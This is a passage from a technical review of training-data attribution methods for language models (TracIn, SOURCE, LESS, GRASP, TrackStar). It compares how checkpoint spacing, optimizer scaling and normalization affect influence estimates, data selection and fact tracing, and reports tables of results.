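| GPT-2, 128-token texts | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 256-token texts | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, 256-token texts | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
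| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

For the language models, basing the influence estimates on AdamW's actual updates raised the correlation by roughly 75% to 110%. The advantage reversed when Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with plain gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.001, the plain-gradient formula reached 0.707 on the smaller network, compared with 0.047 for AdamW-influence. This is good evidence that the gain comes from matching the optimizer, not from Adam's scaling producing better scores in general.

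Matching the optimizer was not enough at high learning rates. On the convolutional network, it raised the correlation sixfold at a rate of 0.001, but only to 0.090. Deng and colleagues broke down the error on the smaller MNIST network and found that, after they corrected for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from the linear estimate of the parameter change. Rounding, nondeterministic hardware and curvature in the test loss together added little. Optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training, where the linear estimate is more accurate.

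### Learning rate and remaining steps

The linear estimate adds error at every step, and adds more when the step is large. In the MNIST experiments, the error in the estimated parameter change grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. For examples used very near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

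The GPT-2 runs suggest that adding updates lowers the correlation more when the learning rate is higher. With 256-token texts, going from 48 updates to 96 cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. The longer run also used twice as much text, so the number of updates may not explain the whole drop.

Deng and colleagues also derived a proxy that estimates the error for each example without retraining. For parameter $j$, the error added at step $t$ is roughly proportional to:

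$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta w_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,j}}}+\frac{(H_t\,\delta w_t)_j^2}{v_{t,j}}\right)$$

The first term comes from changes in the curvature of the loss, and the second from Adam's division by the second moment. The proxy is the sum of these terms over the remaining steps. It requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step, and its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the two MNIST networks at two learning rates. A researcher could use it to flag scores that are probably unreliable, but it estimates the error in the parameters, and only part of that error may affect a particular test example.

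Both terms grow with the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance should halve the error relative to the effect. This is one reason to expect smaller linear errors in Pythia, where each minibatch has 1,024 sequences, than in these experiments, where minibatches had 8 to 64 examples. Pythia's much longer runs and its peak learning rates, all above 0.0001, are reasons to expect larger errors. The small experiments cannot establish which effect would be larger.

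None of these runs tested checkpoint spacing. The longest had 96 updates, less than a tenth of one Pythia checkpoint interval, and Deng and colleagues kept the gradients and optimizer states from every step. The Llama runs were shorter than the 100-step warmup in their settings, so the learning rate was still rising when they ended. A researcher could use the same set-up to test spacing by computing TracIn from every step, every fifth step and every twentieth step, and comparing each version with TSLOO.

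Deng and colleagues also tested different horizons for choosing data during training. They scored each candidate by its estimated effect on validation loss a fixed number of steps later. On the smaller MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A longer horizon accounts for more of the later training but adds more error from the linear approximation. All three horizons are far shorter than the average gap of 500 steps between a Pythia sequence and its next checkpoint.

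Deng and colleagues tested TracIn itself only in an additional data-selection experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on selected parts of the Tulu 3 instruction data and measured perplexity (lower is better) on a question-answering set. When they selected half the data and updated all the parameters, TracIn gave a test perplexity of 2.152. AdamW-influence gave 1.957 when it also selected data from a completed run, and 1.886 when it selected data during training.

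AdamW-influence beat TracIn in every configuration, though sometimes by less than the reported variation between runs. The two methods treat both the optimizer and later training differently, so this comparison can't show which difference matters more.

### Accounting for later training with few checkpoints

Following every step of a long training run is impractical. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise called SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. A few checkpoints are enough to estimate these averages.

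For segment $\ell$, let $\bar g_\ell(z)$ be the average gradient on $z$, $\bar H_\ell$ the average Hessian, and $S_\ell$ the sum of the step sizes. Constant curvature turns the long product of factors into a matrix exponential. Apart from a constant, the score is:

$$\text{SOURCE}(z,z')=g_T(z')^\top\sum_{\ell}\Big[\prod_{\ell'>\ell}e^{-S_{\ell'}\bar H_{\ell'}}\Big]\big(I-e^{-S_\ell\bar H_\ell}\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell(z)$$

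The product runs over the later segments, with the latest on the left, and reduces the effect to account for training in them. The rest of the expression sums the effect of training on $z$ within its own segment, allowing for later training in that segment.

In a direction with curvature $h$, the gradient from segment $\ell$ gets the weight $(1-e^{-S_\ell h})/h$, where $S_\ell$ is the segment's summed step size. Each later segment $\ell'$ multiplies that weight by $e^{-S_{\ell'}h}$. When the curvature is very low, the weight is close to $S_\ell$, which is the weight the segment should have in a checkpoint sum. When the curvature is high, the weight is close to $1/h$, as in an influence function.

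With segments of 1,000 steps, the length of Pythia's checkpoint intervals, the weight in a direction with $\eta h=0.00001$ is 99.5% of the summed step size, and 99% of the effect remains after each later segment. In a direction with $\eta h=0.01$, the weight is only 10% of the summed step size, and less than 0.01% of the effect remains after the next segment. Wide checkpoint intervals also distort a plain sum most in the steep directions, so SOURCE gives little weight to the least reliable part of the score, except in the last segment.

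Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments. They average the gradients and Hessians over the checkpoints in each segment, and approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, which makes the matrix exponential easy to compute. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes six times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same approximation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so the amount of computation depends on the number of segments instead of the number of checkpoints.

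Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models ranging from a 560,000-parameter MNIST network to a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 model. For one test, the linear datamodelling score, they retrained the model between 5 and 100 times on each of 100 random subsets of the training data to average out the randomness of training. They report that SOURCE outperformed existing attribution methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Both are often true of pretrained language models.

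Tests that left out parts of the method showed that an accurate Hessian mattered for good results. Hydra, an earlier method, follows the training path but sets the Hessian to zero, so each factor in the removal formula becomes the identity matrix. Its score then multiplies the training gradients by the final test gradient and leaves out how later steps change the effect.

SOURCE still has spacing error, because averages from a few checkpoints will be wrong if the gradient or curvature changes quickly within a segment. Bae and colleagues recommend using more segments in that case. They also treat the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although consecutive steps start from nearly the same parameters.

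The SOURCE score doesn't depend on exactly when the run used an example. It estimates the average effect of removing the example over random data orders. This average is less noisy than the effect in a single run, but it can't reproduce TSLOO for a particular step. Someone who knows which segment of training contained a Pythia sequence could keep only that segment's term in the sum. Bae and colleagues describe this approach for a model trained on two datasets in turn, where the first dataset's effect must pass through the second stage.

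### Retraining on different subsets

In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) compared attribution scores with retraining for a language model more like Pythia. They used a 50-million-parameter transformer and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. For each of several subsets of the pool, they retrained the model and measured its loss on question-answering benchmarks. They then checked whether each attribution method had ranked the subsets correctly.

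Their version of TracIn used checkpoints saved at steps 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000, weighted by learning rate. It took gradients only from the tenth transformer block and the final normalization layer, scaled them to equal length, and compressed them to 128 numbers. The experiment therefore tested a practical version of TracIn that needs little compute.

Min and colleagues also tested TRAK, which likewise compares compressed gradients, and gave it the same layers, checkpoints and compression as TracIn. Park and colleagues introduced TRAK in 2023 together with the linear datamodelling score, the measure used here. Min and colleagues' own method, GRASP, combines a relevance score for each text with a penalty for subsets whose texts are too similar. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual performance.

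| Benchmark | TracIn | TRAK | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.114 | 0.059 | 0.312 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.220 | 0.167 | 0.457 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | −0.062 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.223 | 0.242 | 0.424 |
| Average | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.361 |

TracIn's correlations are low but positive on all five benchmarks, so it probably has some predictive value. It also did better on average than BM25, a standard word-matching search method, which averaged 0.051. The small differences between TracIn and TRAK may be due to chance. With the 50 subsets used in the SciQ test, a score unrelated to performance would typically have a correlation within about 0.14 of zero.

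Min and colleagues compared two versions of TRAK on SciQ but didn't vary the number of checkpoints for TracIn. The version with five checkpoints and 128 numbers per gradient scored 0.242, while the one with a single checkpoint and 512 numbers scored 0.056. Because the number of checkpoints and the amount of compression both changed, this comparison doesn't show whether more checkpoints help. The larger gradient size may have caused the lower score, since in a separate test of compression alone, the correlation fell from 0.121 with 128 numbers to −0.099 with 512.

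The saved checkpoints also lacked Adam moments, so Min and colleagues could not run LESS in its original form. They left out Adam's scaling, and this version scored 0.163 on SciQ, even though they had chosen its settings using the SciQ results. The experiment therefore does not test whether a preconditioned score would predict retraining better. They could have tested this by re-estimating the second moments from gradients at each checkpoint.

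GRASP's relevance scores alone averaged 0.086, half of TracIn's figure, so its advantage doesn't come from better scores for individual texts. The part of the penalty that compares pairs of training texts averaged 0.246 alone, although its calculation doesn't use the benchmark questions. Min and colleagues had tuned the weights of GRASP's components on development tasks, an advantage that TracIn didn't have. Even so, the result suggests that much of the difference between subsets came from how varied their texts were, which a sum of separate scores can't fully capture.

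Interactions between texts should matter less when the subsets are nearly identical. Min and colleagues varied the share of the pool that each subset kept and compared full GRASP with its relevance scores alone. When subsets kept half of the pool, the correlation was 0.503 for full GRASP and 0.285 for the relevance scores. When they kept 99%, both were 0.210. These comparisons are noisy, since BM25 scored −0.688 when subsets kept 95%. Still, low scores on widely different subsets are only weak evidence about how well TracIn would predict the effect of removing a single text.

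## Evidence from data selection and fact tracing

Most people who compute influence scores want to choose good training data or find the passages from which a model learned a fact. Both tasks mainly require ranking the right examples near the top.

A fairly inaccurate influence score can be good enough for choosing data. Suppose that the true and estimated influences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.62, the figure Nishida and colleagues found for their scores early in Pythia's training. About 29% of the estimates then have the wrong sign, but the examples in the estimated top 5% still have, on average, 62% of the influence of those in the true top 5%. Such scores would be useful for assembling a dataset but unreliable for deciding whether a particular text helped or hurt.

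### LESS and its ablations

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a TracIn-style sum to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task. They trained a model on the highest-scoring 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-response pairs. They tested it on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH (reasoning problems).

The scores need checkpoints from a training run, but the run depends on which data the scores select. Xia and colleagues get around this with a short preliminary run of four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. (They call this run "warmup", but it is unrelated to learning-rate warmup.) The score of a candidate $z$ for a test example $z'$ is:

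$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(w_i,z'),\,\Gamma(w_i,z)\big)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the Adam step that the candidate would produce if it were the only example in its minibatch, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. Averaging the rate prevents an example from scoring higher just because the run would have used it earlier. To reduce computation, Xia and colleagues train only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

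They varied several parts of the method with Llama 2 7B. The table gives scores averaged over the three benchmarks. Training on randomly chosen data gave an average of 46.0.

| Change to the method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized gradients instead of raw ones | 45.7 | 49.3 | 3.6 |
| Four checkpoints instead of one | 47.8 | 49.3 | 1.5 |
| Preliminary run on all the data instead of 5% | 49.3 | 50.5 | 1.2 |
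| Adam steps instead of plain gradients | 49.7 | 50.5 | 0.8 |

Using one checkpoint gave a little over half of the improvement over random selection that using four gave. The gain from four checkpoints appeared on all three benchmarks and was larger than the typical variation between random seeds. Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning, which would make a single checkpoint unrepresentative.

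This comparison also changes how much of the run the sum covers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. The third row is a rough test of that effect. With batches of 128 examples, the checkpoints were about 106 steps apart in the run on 5% of the data and about 2,100 steps apart in the run on all of it. Selection improved despite the twentyfold increase in spacing. More training data probably made the gradients more useful, and any extra spacing error was too small to cancel the benefit.

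The evidence for the Adam correction is weaker. Plain gradients did slightly better on TydiQA, 58.1 against 57.9, and most of the correction's average gain came from BBH. The comparison has no error bars. Xia and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of each gradient component, which approximates Adam's behaviour early in training. This reduced the average to 47.8, so the exact rescaling matters.

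Normalization had the largest effect, and without it the selected data did no better than random data. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, because the loss averages over tokens and the gradients of many tokens partly cancel. For BBH, the responses selected with raw gradients averaged 19 tokens, compared with 101 with normalization and 105 in the whole pool.

Xia and colleagues point out that this is not a failure of the influence formula. A step on a short response may well lower the test loss more than a step on a long one, but a model trained only on short responses gets little practice at writing long ones. Normalizing therefore makes the score a worse estimate of the drop in loss but a better guide to selecting data. Also, the benchmarks measure accuracy, which they found doesn't always improve when the loss falls.

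The scores were also useful for models that weren't used to compute them. Llama 2 13B averaged 54.0 when trained on data chosen with Llama 2 7B's gradients, compared with 53.1 on data chosen with its own. Mistral 7B averaged about 59.4 in both cases. A score based on another model's gradients can't accurately describe how the target model learned, yet the data it selected worked just as well. Transfer was less reliable in a TydiQA test with one random seed, where Llama 2 7B scored from 48.7 to 53.0 on data chosen with three sizes of Pythia, compared with 52.7 on random data.

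### Later tests of selection

*Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) varied the number of checkpoints from one to 20 when choosing training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found no consistent effect on accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on selected CIFAR-100 images, average accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points at each selection size, which is within the variation between runs. The study's other experiments use one checkpoint to save computation.

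More checkpoints helped in *f-INE* (2025), which tests influence scores on a language model fine-tuned on poisoned data. Its main experiments use 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and random subsets of 60 and 80 gave worse results. However, f-INE compares distributions of gradients across checkpoints, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss rare values. A method that adds up gradient products, as TracIn does, may need fewer checkpoints.

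The most direct evidence on spacing for LESS-style scores comes from *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), which measured how stable training gradients were between checkpoints 40 to 240 steps apart. Its method recomputes some of the gradients at a new checkpoint and reuses old ones for the remaining examples. In every setting tested, this recovered the selection from recomputing them all. It also worked better than skipping checkpoints, so some gradients had changed enough to affect the selection. The result may not hold for pretraining, because the study covers post-training and its checkpoints are much closer together than Pythia's, which are 1,000 steps apart.

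*ClusterUCB* (2025) assumes that long intervals between checkpoints make influence estimates highly inaccurate, so it saves computing by scoring fewer examples at each checkpoint. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives more weight to checkpoints before convergence because their gradients should be more informative. The learning-rate weights in LESS already favor earlier checkpoints. If its cosine schedule ends at zero, the first of the four checkpoints gets about 48% of the weight and the last about 2.5%.

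The gains from LESS itself may not carry over to newer models and data. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B from the Tulu 3 collection:

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |
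| Cosine similarity of plain gradients | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |

RDS+ compares the model's internal representations of the examples and needs no gradients. It matched or beat LESS on every benchmark with about half the compute. MMLU scores for the three random draws differed by up to 1.5 points, as much as the average gain from using four checkpoints in the original LESS experiments. Jiao and colleagues changed both the model and the data pool, so it is unclear why LESS's advantage disappeared.

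One study compared pretraining data selection at steps 10,000 and 30,000 of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, but did not vary the number of checkpoints. Selecting data by cosine similarity of gradients improved average accuracy over random selection by 0.8 points at step 10,000 and 0.4 points at step 30,000. A classifier that rates the educational value of text did slightly better at both steps and used about a tenth of the compute.

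Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find a few unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Cosine similarity beat the raw dot product for all three models, and LESS, which adds Adam's scaling, improved the results further for all three. But when the data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, LESS beat plain cosine similarity for only one model. Many of the attribution methods' mistakes in this harder test were refusals that resembled the unsafe examples in style. Denser checkpoints seem unlikely to prevent these mistakes, since a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request can have similar gradients throughout training.

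### Tracing facts with a few checkpoints

Fact tracing requires more precision than data selection, because the user wants the particular passages behind a statement. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a test for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 580 million parameters, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They then tested how well each method found the sentences that state a given fact, using facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

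For each fact, the methods ranked all the correct sentences along with about 300 distractors. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the position of the first correct sentence. The score is 1 if the first correct sentence is always at the top of the ranking and 0.5 if it is always second.

Akyürek and colleagues used three checkpoints, spaced evenly by training loss instead of by step. They computed the scores twice, once with checkpoints from fine-tuning and once with those from the original pretraining.

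| Method | Fine-tuning checkpoints | Pretraining checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, three checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.624 |
| TracIn, best single checkpoint | 0.491 | 0.630 |
| TracIn, average of the three single checkpoints | 0.484 | 0.593 |
| TracIn without optimizer scaling | 0.447 | 0.552 |
| TracIn without normalization | 0.452 | 0.295 |
| BM25 word matching | 0.776 | 0.776 |

The best single checkpoint did slightly better than all three together, but Akyürek and colleagues identified it from the test results. Someone choosing a pretraining checkpoint at random would expect 0.593, so summing three protects against a bad choice. With the fine-tuning checkpoints, the number made almost no difference. (The recall figures for single checkpoints duplicate the reciprocal ranks, apparently by mistake, so they can't settle the question.)

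The optimizer correction divides gradients using the second-moment estimates from Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory. With the pretraining checkpoints, it raised the score by 0.072, much more than the scores varied between samples of questions. With the fine-tuning checkpoints, the gain was 0.038, which was within that variation. Normalization again mattered more, at least for the pretraining checkpoints, where it more than doubled the score.

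The pretraining checkpoints did better even though they predate the fine-tuning. Their gradients can't reflect how the fine-tuning sentences changed the model, so the better ranking must come from something else, such as similar content. Pretraining had included Wikipedia, but the model still got these facts wrong when fine-tuning began.

Akyürek and colleagues also discuss what they call saturation. If a model already predicts a fact correctly and with high confidence when the traced period begins, its test gradient is close to zero throughout, and the score contains little information. Extra checkpoints within the same period wouldn't help, because the checkpoints have to cover the time when the model learned the fact.

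To reduce this problem and the advantage of word matching, they repeated the test with invented entities that appeared under several names. TracIn then ranked a correct sentence first for every question, while BM25 scored 0.877. Jiao and colleagues got a similar reversal by swapping names in the training sentences, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". On Pythia-1B, cosine similarity of gradients scored 0.836, compared with 0.771 for BM25 and 0.772 for LESS, so Adam's scaling did not improve the score here.

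### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient-based tracing to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire 160-billion-token training corpus. Its method, TrackStar, uses a single checkpoint from the end of training. The compressed gradients of the 365 million training passages take up 87 terabytes, and each additional checkpoint would add another 87. At this model size, accuracy was still improving with larger compressed gradients, so extra storage might be better used for larger gradients than for a second checkpoint.

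TrackStar divides both the training and the test gradient by the square root of Adafactor's second moment, then adjusts for correlations between gradient components and normalizes the result. Dividing both gradients makes the method closer to an influence function, with the second moments as a rough measure of curvature, so TrackStar's results don't directly test the preconditioned TracIn formula.

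Chang and colleagues measured how well each method found sentences that state a given fact among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They also trained the final model for one step on each of the ten highest-ranked sentences separately and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
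| Normalized | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Normalized, with optimizer scaling | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Normalized, with correlation adjustment | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Normalized, with both | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |

Normalization alone quadrupled the reciprocal rank. Optimizer scaling then gave a modest gain, but added almost nothing once the method adjusted for correlations. TrackStar outperforms the version with both because it also downweights gradient components that all the test questions share, such as those from the question template's wording.

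BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state a fact, but training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. The differences were similar when Chang and colleagues searched the model's actual training corpus. A passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for 84.5% of questions with BM25 and 51.5% with TrackStar, while the average increase in probability was 0.83% for BM25 and 2.11% for TrackStar. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top result was a passage about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. That passage doesn't support the fact, but it may strengthen the model's tendency to answer such questions with a similar name.

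An influence score is therefore not always wrong when it gives a low rank to a passage that states the fact. BM25's advantage depends partly on what the user wants. Someone checking whether a claim has a source should probably start with word matching, while someone studying why the model produces the claim has more reason to use gradients.

The one-step training test suits a score from the final checkpoint, because both describe a passage's effect on the finished model. It doesn't show the passage's effect when the original run used it, perhaps 100,000 steps earlier. Chang and colleagues suggest that TrackStar finds fewer relevant passages for very common facts partly because the model learned those facts early and their gradients had shrunk by the end. Earlier checkpoints might recover some of these passages, but the published comparisons don't include a multi-checkpoint version. Researchers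 could test this at a smaller scale with Pythia's checkpoints, repeating the one-step training at the checkpoint just before each passage's original use.
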